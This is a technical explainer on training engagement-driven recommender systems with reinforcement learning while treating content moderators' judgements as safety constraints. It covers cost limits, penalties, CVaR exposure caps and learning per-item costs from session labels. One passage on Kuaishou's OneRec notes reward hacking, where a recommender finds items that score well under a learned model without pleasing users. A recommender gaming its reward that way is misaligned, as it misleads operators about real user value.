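# Reinforcement learning for recommender systems with moderator feedback as safety constraints

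## What do a learning recommender and a content moderator each do?

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person sees next from a very large stock. Short-video apps, music services, online shops and social networks all use one. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its earlier choices how to maximise a measured reward over time. Some platforms have used it to train recommenders for engagement over hours or months, whereas older systems aimed for the next click. Content moderation is a separate job, usually done by separate staff, who decide which items break the platform's rules and what should happen to them. An operator can combine the two by training a recommender for engagement and using moderators' judgements to limit how much harmful content it shows. Researchers usually write this problem as a constrained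 Markov decision process, in which the recommender maximises reward while keeping the expected amount of harmful content shown below a limit.

### One request through a feed

When someone opens a feed, the platform has a fraction of a second to choose what to show. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, handles more than 400,000 requests a second and allows less than half a second for each, according to its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). No model can examine billions of items closely in that time, so platforms split the work into stages. In the typical pipeline that *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes, a candidate generation stage uses methods that need little computation to select a small subset of the catalogue, a ranking stage scores that subset with a more computationally demanding model, and a re-ranking stage adjusts the order for aims such as diversity, fairness and revenue.

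The social network X published code for its For You feed on January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), and updated it in May. According to the description X (2026) supplies with the code, the system handles a request by first fetching the user's recent activity and the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers candidates from recent posts by those accounts and from posts across the rest of the network. For the second group, one model represents the user as a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and a search returns the posts whose numbers best match the user's. A first round of filters removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked authors, and posts with muted words.

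Scoring comes next. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, predicts the probability of 15 different actions for each remaining post. They include liking, replying, sharing and lingering, and also tapping "not interested", blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

The system scores each post with a weighted sum of predictions about what the user will do. Likes and shares carry positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The system lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, keeps the highest-scoring posts, and then filters out any that are deleted, spam, violent or gory. The platform's own judgment of a post is applied only in this final filter, as a decision to keep or remove it.

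### A session as a sequence of decisions

A session is a run of interactions with little time between them. Each item the system shows changes what it knows about the user, what the user feels like watching next, and whether the user stays at all. A ranker that treats every request as a fresh problem ignores this. Reinforcement learning builds it in, through a model called a Markov decision process. On a short-video session its parts look like this:

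- The state $s_t$ is what the system knows at step $t$: the videos the user has watched so far, how long each one held the user, the time of day.
- The action $a_t$ is the video it shows next.
- The reward $r_t$ is the number it receives in return, for example seconds watched.
- The transition is the change from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ once the user has reacted. It is partly random, since nobody can predict exactly what a user will do.
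- The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule for choosing: the probability of showing video $a$ in state $s$.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a second of watching ten videos from now counts for about a third of a second now.

The quantity to maximise is the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards over the session. Two value functions express it. One gives the return the system can expect from a state if it keeps following its policy:

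$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The other, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, gives the return it can expect from showing video $a$ first and following the policy from then on.

Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, defined these elements for music recommendation and trained their policy on Yambda-5B, a public dataset. The state is the listening history, and the action is the next track. A like earns a reward of 1, and playing the track earns up to 0.1 more, depending on how much of it the user hears. They set $\gamma$ to 0.9.

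Suppose a user would watch video A for 40 seconds and then close the app, but would watch video B for 25 seconds and then two more videos for 25 seconds each. A ranker that scores only the next view by watch time picks A. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return from A is 40 and the return from B is 25 + 22.5 + 20.25 = 67.75, so a policy that maximises return picks B.

That calculation does not depend on what the videos contain. If footage of a real assault keeps people watching, it gets a high value for the same reason a good cooking video does. An operator who wants to limit harm therefore needs a second number, a safety cost, which the system incurs when it shows an item that moderators judge harmful, or would if they saw it.

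### From the next click to long-term return

The best-known early case comes from YouTube. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) trained one of the site's candidate generators with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. For each recommendation in the logs, REINFORCE raises the probability of showing that video in that state, in proportion to the reward that followed. The team counted reward over the next 4 to 10 hours and assigned zero reward to videos that nobody clicked.

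The logs came from older recommenders. A learner trained on them without correction copies those recommenders, because the videos they showed most often collect the most reward. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each logged event by the new policy's probability of showing that video divided by the old policy's. If the new policy is twice as likely to show it, the event counts double. In live tests, the corrected model proposed far more videos that the old one had neglected, and users watched 0.53% more videos, though total viewing time did not change significantly. A further correction, for the fact that a screen holds several recommendations at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. Engineers also use this reweighting for off-policy evaluation, estimating from old logs how a new policy would perform. The weights multiply from step to step, so these estimates become very noisy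 over long sessions.

A learning recommender needs to try videos whose reward is still unknown, and the textbook method is to show some at random. Chen and colleagues ruled that out for YouTube because it would most likely produce inappropriate recommendations. Instead, they sampled from videos the model already rated highly. This is a sensible precaution, but their objective contains no separate penalty for harm. Their system was also only one of many candidate generators, and a separate ranking model selected what users finally saw.

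In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) extended the horizon from hours to months, aiming to recommend Spotify podcasts that people would still be playing 60 days later. Estimating $Q$ directly was close to hopeless because one recommendation's tiny effect on two months of listening is hard to detect amid ordinary variation in behaviour. They therefore assumed that recommendations have long-term benefits mainly by starting habits with particular shows. This let them predict separately whether a user will try a show and how much a first listen raises the chance of a lasting habit. The shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. In one A/B test, which compares randomly assigned groups of users, the method raised listening time from recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the users it affected. The researchers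 estimate that their assumptions reduced the data they needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a generic approach.

These two systems are not typical of what large platforms run now. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes YouTube's newer retrieval model, which starts from a language model and learns to predict which video a user clicked. A handcrafted reward determines which clicks enter the training data, but the training is supervised learning, with no return over a session. Netflix tested a language-model ranker, described in *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026), trained with a loss that gives more weight to more valuable viewing. At Pinterest, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, judged reinforcement learning hard to run in production and looked for signals within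 or soon after a session that predict whether people come back. Saves and deep exploration predicted coming back well, but shallow browsing across many topics did not once the researchers controlled for how much each user had seen.

Kuaishou has gone furthest with reinforcement learning, using one model's scores as the reward for training another. Its OneRec model replaces the separate stages with a single network that generates a code for the next video, and by June 2025 it handled about a quarter of requests in the company's main apps. For 1% of users in the training stream, OneRec generates 512 candidate videos, a second model scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring videos more likely. The scoring model learned from engagement records such as clicks, long views and likes. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method in the company's shopping service,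 where the ranking model supplies the reward for the retrieval model.

Matveev and colleagues object that this kind of training makes the recommender agree with the ranker but does not optimise long-term reward. The objection seems right for the designs described here. It also applies to recent research by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), who train for the next item against a fixed scoring model in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*. A learned score is also open to reward hacking, in which the recommender finds items that score well without pleasing anyone. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives this as a reason to move towards feedback from real users.

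An operator can penalise harmful items in either kind of training, but only a system that optimises over the whole session also accounts for how showing one video changes the harmful content a user will see later.

### What moderators decide

Moderation starts from a platform's published rules on matters such as violence, sexual content, harassment and fraud. Reviewers usually also get longer internal guidance on how to apply them. Far more material arrives than people can look at, so the platform relies on user reports and automated classifiers to pick out items that need attention. Classifiers are models that estimate the probability that an item breaks a given rule. The code X released in May 2026 includes some for spam and for policy enforcement. When the estimated probability is very high, the platform may act without waiting for a person. Other flagged items go into a queue for moderators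 to review, which software typically orders by likely severity or by how many people are viewing each item.

The moderator then has roughly four options:

- Keep the item, with no change.
- Remove it, so that nobody can see it.
- Restrict it, for example with an age limit, a warning screen or a block in one country.
- Make it ineligible for recommendation. The item stays on its author's page, and people who look for it can still find it, but the feed may not offer it to anyone.

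Removal and ineligibility have the same effect on the recommender, since either takes the item out of the candidates. A restriction is harder to handle because the item's safety cost also depends on who is watching. A video with an age limit, for example, may be acceptable for an adult but not for a 14-year-old.

Borderline content comes close to breaking the rules without doing so. Suppose a platform bans graphic footage of injuries, and someone uploads a compilation of car crashes in which every clip stops just before impact. Under that rule, a moderator has to keep it. The operator may still not want the feed to recommend it to people who never asked for it, especially repeatedly. But if the moderator's form only asks whether an item breaks a rule, the recommender receives the same label for the crash compilation as for a gardening video. Limiting borderline content requires an extra category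 or a graded score.

A moderator who removes a post has judged it against a written rule, and that decision should hold however popular the post is. Users' negative feedback can instead express a taste, as when they tap "not interested". A report alleges that something is wrong with a post, but people also report posts because they disagree with them or dislike the author. Reports also miss violations, because an audience that enjoys rule-breaking content will like it, share it and never report it. In X's formula, a predicted report lowers a post's score, but enough predicted likes can outweigh it.

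Engagement data also arrives at a much higher rate than moderator labels. Every view produces a record of how long it lasted, and Kuaishou's training pipeline for OneRec takes in about 18 billion samples a day. A moderator labels an item only after a person or an automated system has flagged it and it has come up in the review queue. By then, a popular short video may already have had most of its audience. One label covers every later view of the same item, which narrows the gap, but new uploads arrive unlabeled and most items never get a label. A missing label can mean either that the item is harmless or that nobody has reviewed it. In terms of the decision process, the recommender receives its reward at nearly every step, but the safety cost of most steps is still unknown when the session ends.

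## How is a moderator's judgement turned into a constraint?

Suppose for now that the system knows the safety cost of every video, whether or not a moderator has reviewed it. At each step of a session it then has two numbers, the reward $r_t$ and the safety cost $c_t$. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the states, actions and transitions of the ordinary kind and adds a limit $d$ on the second number:

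$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

The system looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost is at most $d$. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) sets out a general form that allows any number of costs, each with its own limit. An operator could set a strict limit for graphic violence and a looser one for borderline content, and a policy would have to meet both.

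*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023) already formulates short-video feeds this way, with watch time as the main goal and likes, follows and shares as constraints. Moderators' judgements can replace these user signals without changing the mathematics, but the operator has to decide what to count, over what period, and how much of it to accept.

### The cost, the limit and the horizon

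The simplest safety cost is 1 when the feed shows a video that breaks the rules and 0 otherwise. An operator can also grade the cost, say 1 for a fraudulent advert and 10 for footage of a real killing, but must then justify treating one showing of the footage as being as bad as ten showings of the advert. Setting a separate limit for each harm avoids this comparison. The cost can also depend on the state as well as the video, so it can be higher for the fifth car-crash compilation in a row than for the first.

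The violation rate that $d$ allows depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose an operator wants a violating-view rate of at most 0.1%, meaning that at most one view in a thousand is of a video that breaks the rules. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10 over a long session, so the target becomes $d = 0.01$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, they add up to 100, and the same target becomes $d = 0.1$. An engineer who raises $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 to improve watch time but leaves $d$ at 0.01 unintentionally makes the safety limit ten times stricter.

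Discounting also shrinks harm that comes late. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a violating video in twentieth place adds only 0.135 times as much cost as one in first place, and it is hard to see why footage of an assault should matter less because it came at the end of a session. Gu and colleagues list two other forms of limit that avoid this. One averages the cost over the $T$ steps of a session:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\right] \le d$$

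If all sessions have the same length, this is a limit on the violating-view rate. The other form limits how often a session goes badly:

$$P\left(\sum_{t} c_t \le b\right) \ge \eta$$

With $b = 0$ and $\eta = 0.98$, at least 98% of sessions must contain no violating view. In a 20-video session with an independent 0.1% risk at each step, the two forms are nearly equivalent, because $0.999^{20}$ is about 0.98. They differ more when the risk is concentrated in a few sessions.

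Limiting the rate of violating views has different effects from limiting their total. A policy can halve the rate by adding 20 harmless videos to a session of 20, even though the user still sees as much harmful material as before. A limit on the total prevents this. But if the operator applies the same total to every session, the limit is much stricter per video for someone who watches for three hours than for someone who watches for five minutes. It also resets whenever the user reopens the app. At 0.02 expected violating views per session, a person who opens the app 30 times a day can expect 0.6 of them daily. For frequent users, a daily or monthly limit fits the harm better, though the system then has to keep a running total for each user across sessions.

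In the discounted and averaged forms, the limit applies to the expected cost, so individual sessions can exceed it. If a policy's expected cost is exactly at a limit of 0.02, a user who sees one violating video in a session of 20 has still incurred 50 times that amount.

### Filter, penalty or constraint

An operator can build the moderator's judgement into the list of candidates, the reward, or a separate constraint.

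A filter removes items from the candidates, as the last step of X's feed does. This is the right treatment for a video that a moderator has reviewed and removed, since no amount of watch time would justify showing it. A cost limit above zero applies to videos whose status is uncertain, where the system has only a probability that a moderator would object, and doesn't permit showing known violations. A filter has to turn each of those probabilities into a yes or a no, usually by blocking everything above a threshold. Some filters come with a statistical guarantee on how much harmful material gets through. But a filter that judges each video separately doesn't account for how many risky videos the user has already seen, or how much engagement the feed loses by blocking this one.

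A penalty keeps the video available and makes it less attractive. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) defines the penalised reward as

$$\hat{r}(\lambda, s, a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of safety cost. The negative weight on predicted reports in X's scoring formula is a penalty of this kind, with users' reports in place of moderators' decisions. Engineers like penalties because, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again and standard algorithms can solve it. The difficulty is in choosing $\lambda$. If the reward is watch time, the operator has to declare how many seconds of viewing one violating view is worth. Few people could answer that with any confidence, and the answer still would not tell them how many violating views to expect.

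With a constraint, the operator sets a limit on harm, and the algorithm calculates how heavily to penalise violations so that the best policy under that penalty meets the limit. This penalty weight is the Lagrange multiplier. It still weighs seconds of engagement against violations, but nobody has to guess it beforehand.

### Two kinds of video

An example with invented figures shows the difference. A feed has two kinds of video, which software sorts before any moderator sees them. An ordinary video earns 30 seconds of watch time on average and has a 0.05% chance of breaking the rules, as a moderator would judge it. A borderline-looking video earns 45 seconds and has a 2% chance. The operator allows rule-breaking videos to make up at most 0.1% of views. The example assumes that showing one video does not affect what happens later, so averages per view are enough.

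If a share $x$ of views goes to borderline videos, the limit requires

$$0.0005\,(1-x) + 0.02\,x \le 0.001$$

which gives $x \le 0.0005/0.0195$, or 2.56%. More borderline videos mean more watch time, so the best permitted policy uses the whole allowance. At each step it shows a borderline video with probability 0.0256.

| What the feed shows | Borderline share | Watch time per view | Violating-view rate |
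|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos only | 0% | 30.0 s | 0.05% |
| The best permitted mix | 2.56% | 30.4 s | 0.10% |
| Borderline videos only | 100% | 45.0 s | 2.00% |

If a fixed penalty of $\lambda$ seconds per violating view replaces the limit, no value of $\lambda$ selects the permitted mix, in which 2.56% of the videos shown are borderline. An ordinary video is worth $30 - 0.0005\lambda$ and a borderline one $45 - 0.02\lambda$. The two values are equal when $\lambda = 15/0.0195$, which is about 769 seconds. At 700 seconds the borderline video is worth more, so the policy shows only borderline videos and the violating-view rate is 20 times the limit. At 800 seconds the ordinary video is worth more, so the policy never shows a borderline one. When the two values are equal, every mix scores the same, so the penalty does not favor 2.56% over 100%.

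The jump is abrupt because the example has only two kinds of video. In a real catalogue, engagement and risk vary by small degrees, and a fixed penalty sets the minimum watch time a video must add per unit of added risk. Some value of $\lambda$ will then bring the feed close to the limit, but the operator has to find it by trial, and it changes when the content changes. Suppose the operator in the example has chosen 800 seconds, and a new trend raises the watch time of borderline videos from 45 seconds to 46. The crossing point rises to about 821 seconds, and the feed switches from showing no borderline videos to showing only borderline videos. Under the constraint, the permitted share of borderline videos stays at 2.56%, because it depends only on the violation rates.

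A penalty does better if it applies only when the policy's total expected cost exceeds the limit. *CSPO* (2026) analyses penalties of this kind. If the penalty is proportional to the excess, any rate above 769 seconds produces the permitted mix in this example, because borderline videos incur no penalty up to the limit and a penalty larger than their reward beyond it. If the penalty grows with the square of the excess, the policy settles somewhat over the limit with any finite coefficient. In this example, a coefficient of 3.85 million still leaves the violating-view rate at 0.11%, above the 0.10% limit. In deep reinforcement learning, according to *CSPO*, the large coefficients that penalties on the excess often need can make training noisier and the resulting policy too cautious. These penalties also require an estimate of the policy's total expected cost, which is the only extra information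 a constraint needs.

Under the constraint, the 769 seconds become the Lagrange multiplier, which is the marginal rate at which average watch time rises as the limit is relaxed. Raising the limit from 0.1% to 0.2% of views would add about 0.77 seconds of watch time to the average view.

Algorithms usually find that penalty by adjusting it as they go. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a scheme in which the system runs one policy for a fixed period, then raises the penalty on any requirement it has missed and lowers the penalty on any it has more than met. In the two-video feed, the penalty would hover around 769 seconds, and the feed would alternate between periods with only borderline videos and longer periods with none. The violating-view rate would be 2% in the borderline periods and 0.05% in the others, and could average 0.1% over time.

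### What an average hides

An average over people can mislead in the same way. The system could show only borderline videos to 2.56% of users and none to the rest, instead of making 2.56% of every user's videos borderline. Both policies average 30.4 seconds of watch time per view and have a violating-view rate of 0.1%, so the constraint doesn't distinguish between them. In a 20-video session, each user in the small group can expect 0.4 violating views and has a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one. Everyone else can expect 0.01 violating views. If the system spread the borderline videos evenly, every user would expect 0.02.

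Training a recommender for engagement favours the uneven policy. Suppose most people watch a borderline video for 31 seconds, one second longer than an ordinary one, while a few watch it for 60. Showing the video uses the same amount of the allowance for either group, but adds 30 times as much extra watch time in the second. The policy that maximises watch time under a platform-wide limit therefore shows borderline videos to the second group first. Better personalisation lets the system direct the risk more precisely at the people who find this material hardest to stop watching.

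Watch time is weak evidence of consent, though for car-crash compilations those people may be getting what they want. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may watch extreme dieting videos longer than anyone else and may be harmed most by them. Repeated exposure may also do more damage than the same number of views spread over many people. If it does, a limit on the average count underestimates the harm when a few people account for most of the views.

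The problem also arises outside feeds. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) starts from the observation that a policy that is best on average may not be best for particular individuals. It defines individual harm counterfactually, by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. This definition is more demanding than a count of violating views and much harder to measure, because nobody observes the session a user did not have. Exposure is a cruder measure, but a platform can estimate it for every account.

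### Limiting the exposure of the worst-off

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome among the worst-off fraction of cases. Let $C$ be the number of violating views a user can expect in a 20-video session, and $\alpha$ the fraction of users to look at, for example 5%. Rank users from most to least exposed, take the top 5%, and average their $C$. An equivalent formula is easier to use in training:

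$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - \nu,\, 0)\big]\right\}$$

Here $\nu$ is a cut-off between the worst-off users and the rest, and the second term averages how far users' values of $C$ exceed it. In the uneven policy, 2.56% of users have $C = 0.4$ and the others have $C = 0.01$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the minimum is at $\nu = 0.01$, and the formula gives $0.01 + 20 \times 0.0256 \times 0.39$, or about 0.21. When everyone receives the same mix, the CVaR is 0.02, the same as the average. A CVaR limit of 0.05 would rule out the uneven policy and permit the uniform one.

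That result depends on treating each user as a case. If the operator instead ranks single sessions by the violating views they actually contained, the two policies score the same. Under either policy, about 2% of sessions contain a violating view, so the worst 5% of sessions include all of them and average $0.02/0.05 = 0.4$ violating views. A single session doesn't show whether a user saw a violating view by chance or because the policy exposes that user to more of them. To distinguish the two, the system has to estimate each user's expected exposure or add up what each user has seen over a long period.

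CVaR is still an average, but over fewer people. If the all-borderline group shrinks to 0.25% of users, the CVaR at 5% is just under 0.03, which satisfies a limit of 0.05 even though each member of the group is as exposed as before. A smaller $\alpha$ protects smaller groups but leaves less data for estimating the tail. With $\alpha = 0.01$, only one simulated user in a hundred contributes to the estimate.

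Most work that applies CVaR to recommendation does not concern harmful content. *Safe Collaborative Filtering* (2023) applies it to users' loss, a measure of how badly the recommender serves them, to improve results for the users it serves worst. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) tests its method on advertising, where the policy maximises the value of a customer over 15 time steps while a constraint bounds the tail risk. The constrained policies earned less on average than those trained without the constraint, but did better in the worst cases. The risk was a poor return for the advertiser, so the experiment supports the method but provides no evidence about its effect on what users see.

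The closest precedent for a feed is *Building Healthy Recommendation Sequences for Everyone* by Singh, Halpern and colleagues (2020). Their policy has two objectives, positive feedback from users and the healthiness of the sequence of items each user receives. The researchers argue that simply balancing the two can still leave a small group of users with unhealthy sequences, so they trained the policy to raise positive feedback while keeping health high for the worst-off users. In simulation, the most vulnerable users received fewer unhealthy recommendations, and satisfaction fell little.

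This is evidence that a learner can protect the tail without losing most of the engagement, at least where the simulation is realistic. Simulated users respond as their designers programmed them to, so the experiment did not test whether real people who seek out unhealthy material would accept the substitutes or leave.

### A limit for each user

CVaR protects the worst-off users as a group. A stricter rule keeps the expected cost for each user $u$ below a limit $d_u$. If $d_u$ is 0.02 per 20 videos for everyone in the two-video feed, nobody can receive more than 2.56% borderline videos, and the uneven policy violates the constraint for every member of the small group.

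Borgs et al. use a constraint of this form for the opposite purpose, to ensure that everyone sees some of what other people see. For each user, the probability of seeing a category of content must be at least some fraction of the average probability across the population. A fraction of 0 allows full personalisation, and a fraction of 1 gives everyone the same distribution. An operator could reverse the rule to cap each user's exposure to risky material at, say, twice the average. This cap would rise whenever average exposure rose, so the operator would also need an absolute limit.

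The safety cost can also differ from person to person. A film in which a dog dies breaks no rule, but it may be a bad recommendation for someone who asked to avoid such scenes. *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in conversational recommenders, which are language models that suggest films or games in reply to a written request. In one example, someone wants a film for an eight-year-old girl, with a heroine who fights monsters, and mentions a severe phobia of firearms. *Resident Evil* fits the plot but features firearms, while *Coraline* meets both requirements.

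To measure such failures, the team built a benchmark from Reddit conversations, with risk scores for 24,408 films and 9,722 games. A language model assigned each film conversation one of 20 sensitivities, and the researchers added a matching sentence to the user's request, such as a plea to avoid excessive gore. The risk score of a film starts from a parents' guide that grades five kinds of content, including violence and frightening scenes, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). For a user who avoids gore, violence has a weight of 1 and frightening scenes a weight of 0.3. A film with moderate violence and mild frights scores

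$$\frac{1 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1}{3 \times 1.3} = 0.59$$

which is under the threshold of 0.66, so it counts as safe. With severe violence it would score 0.85 and count as a violation. Warning tags from a site where viewers record upsetting scenes override the calculation. If a tag matches the user's sensitivity, the score is 1.

The model first learns to imitate recommendation lists from which the researchers have removed unsafe titles, along with short explanations of the removals. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for naming a correct title and for giving ten suggestions, and penalises it for each unsafe title. The penalty is largest at the top of the list, where people are most likely to look, and halves by third place. Hao and colleagues describe the problem as satisfying each user's constraints, but their training objective uses a penalty with a fixed weight and sets no limit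 on violations.

Violations fell steeply nonetheless. Of the first five films suggested by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 35.1% violated the user's constraint, compared with 1.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model that had received the full training. Llama's ten suggestions contained 11.1% of the correct titles, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.2. Reinforcement learning accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Llama's violation rate was 21.8% before this training, 2.2% after the imitation stage and 1.2% after reinforcement learning.

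Human checks make the result look somewhat weaker, because they suggest that the automatic scores miss many violations. Annotators rated 150 sets of suggestions and found violations in 0.43% and 0.41% of items from two versions of the system, compared with 0.06% and 0.22% under automatic scoring. These rates are all low, but in a separate check of 50 test cases, the films that the benchmark had kept as correct answers respected the user's constraint only 74% of the time.

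The violation rates are also averages over all test conversations. Fear of needles accounts for 0.01% of the film conversations, or about two out of 21,425, so the system could fail those users every time and still have a violation rate near zero.

The labels in *SafeCRS* come from parents' guides, viewers' tags and age ratings. Hao and colleagues suggest that a platform's moderation labels could serve in other domains, once someone has mapped them to users' sensitivities. A label that records only whether a video stays up is not enough to limit borderline content, and it would not be enough to set a limit for each user either. For that, reviewers would have to record what a video contains and how severe it is, which takes longer than choosing between keep and remove.

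## How can a system learn what is harmful from a few human reviews?

A constrained recommender needs a safety cost for every candidate, but moderators have labelled only a small fraction of them. A cost model, which is a classifier trained on moderator labels, supplies the missing costs. For a video nobody has reviewed, it estimates the probability $q(x)$ that a moderator would object. The features $x$ are whatever software can extract, such as the images, sound, caption and account history.

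When each label belongs to one video, training is routine. Let $y_i$ be 1 for a reviewed video that broke the rules and 0 for one that did not. Training adjusts the model to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the $n$ reviewed videos:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log q(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-q(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

The loss is lowest when $q(x)$ matches the actual share of violations among videos with features $x$. If 2% of car-crash compilations break the rules, a well-trained model assigns each unreviewed one 0.02, and the recommender can count that number toward its safety limit when it shows the video. Companies now build such classifiers by adapting general-purpose language models, and *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to train them.

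Some harm comes from a series of videos rather than a single one. A reviewer may find 20 dieting videos in a teenager's session, none of which breaks a rule, and still judge that the feed should not have served them in a row. The reviewer can record that judgement by labelling the whole session. But the label does not show which videos contributed to the harm, so training the cost model involves a credit assignment problem.

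### From a flagged session to a cost for each video

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, proposed a method for this called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback, or RLSF. They had robots and self-driving cars in mind, where a person can often tell that a drive was dangerous without being able to write a formula for danger. The operator knows the cost limit but not the cost, and every step is either safe (cost 0) or unsafe (cost 1). Training repeats a cycle:

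1. The current policy produces a batch of trajectories, which are records of states and actions. On a feed, a trajectory would be a session.
2. An evaluator looks at some of them. Each one comes in segments of $k$ steps, and the evaluator marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens anywhere in it.
3. A neural network learns from these labels to predict whether each single step is safe.
4. A constrained reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the predicted costs in place of the real ones.

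Let $p_t$ be the network's estimate of the probability that step $t$ is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so the estimated probability of a "safe" label is the product $\prod_t p_t$. The textbook way to train the network is maximum likelihood, which makes the labels that the evaluator actually gave as probable as possible. With $y = 1$ for a safe segment and $y = 0$ for an unsafe one, the loss to minimise is

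$$-\Big[\,y \log \prod_t p_t + (1-y)\log\Big(1-\prod_t p_t\Big)\Big]$$

This method fails on long segments. An untrained network gives each step a probability of around 0.5 of being safe, and over a session of 20 videos the product is about one in a million. Over the 500-step episodes in some of Chirra and colleagues' tests, it is below $10^{-150}$. An unsafe label then changes almost nothing, because the network already rates the segment as almost certainly unsafe, while a safe label requires an enormous correction. When the researchers tried this method, the gradients used to adjust the network either exploded or vanished.

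Their remedy is a surrogate loss, one that is easier to minimise. It replaces $1-\prod_t p_t$, the probability that at least one step is unsafe, with $\prod_t (1-p_t)$, the probability that every step is. As a description of a flagged session this is plainly wrong, since most of the videos in it are probably fine. But the logarithm now splits into one term per step:

$$L^{\text{sur}} = -\Big[\,y \sum_t \log p_t + (1-y)\sum_t \log(1-p_t)\Big]$$

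Each step inherits its segment's label, and the network trains on single steps like an ordinary classifier. The surrogate loss is an upper bound on the original loss because $\prod_t(1-p_t)$ never exceeds $1-\prod_t p_t$, so reducing the surrogate tightens the limit on how large the original can be.

The network's best answer for any kind of step is easy to work out. Let $d_g$ be how often that kind of step appears in safe segments and $d_b$ how often it appears in unsafe ones. Its share of the loss is $-[d_g \log p + d_b \log(1-p)]$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

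$$p^{*} = \frac{d_g}{d_g + d_b}$$

RLSF assigns a step a cost of 1 when this estimate is below one half, which happens when the step appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

### Guilt by association

Suppose that some users who watch clips of animal cruelty also watch harmless videos of rescued pets. The rescue videos appear 1,000 times in the sessions that reviewers label, and 600 of those appearances are in sessions flagged because of a cruelty clip. Then $p^{*} = 400/1000 = 0.4$, and the cost model counts every rescue video as a full violation. If only 450 of the appearances were in flagged sessions, $p^{*}$ would be 0.55 and the cost would be zero.

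What the system learns depends heavily on which sessions reviewers see. In a random sample from a feed with a violating-view rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of 20-video sessions contain a violation, so a harmless type of video would need a very strong correlation with violations to reach the halfway mark. But software fills review queues with suspicious material. If 60% of the reviewed sessions contain a violation, any harmless type spread evenly across them ends up at 0.4, below the halfway mark, and the cost model classifies most of the catalogue as harmful.

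Shorter segments reduce the error, and it disappears when each segment is a single step. But a 20-video session then needs 20 labels instead of one. Chirra and colleagues had to collect a label for every step in their driving simulator because the untrained policy drove so badly that an evaluator would have marked every long segment unsafe, leaving nothing to learn from.

In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) returned to fitting the labels directly. Their model gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the probability that the trajectory is still acceptable. To keep long products stable, they add the factors' logarithms and cap how much any one step can lower the total. In the pet example, a low factor for rescue videos would make their 400 appearances in accepted sessions improbable, and the cruelty clips already explain the flagged sessions. The best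 fit therefore gives rescue videos factors close to 1 and cruelty clips low ones. If rescue videos appeared only in sessions with cruelty clips, no method could separate the two from session labels alone.

Low and colleagues' method also works without a known cost limit. Instead, the operator sets the share of trajectories that must be acceptable. The experiments set this share at 90% and covered 12 simulated robot control tasks, tests with noisy labels, and a small study with human feedback.

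### What the experiments measured

All the evidence for RLSF comes from robot and driving simulations, and the evaluator was a script with access to the true cost. Chirra and colleagues compared the method with an established algorithm that knew the true cost from the start. In 7 of 11 robot tasks, RLSF earned roughly 80% of the reward that the informed algorithm earned in its best run. Four of the tasks, each with one label per trajectory, give an idea of the range:

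| Task | Reward, cost known (best run) | Reward, cost learned (average) | Steps in violation, cost learned | Trajectories labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker under a speed limit | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.05% | 4,170 |
| Running robot under a speed limit | 2,787 | 2,113 | 0.06% | 4,113 |
| Swimmer that must not pass a line | 22.6 | 16.1 | 0.01% | 647 |
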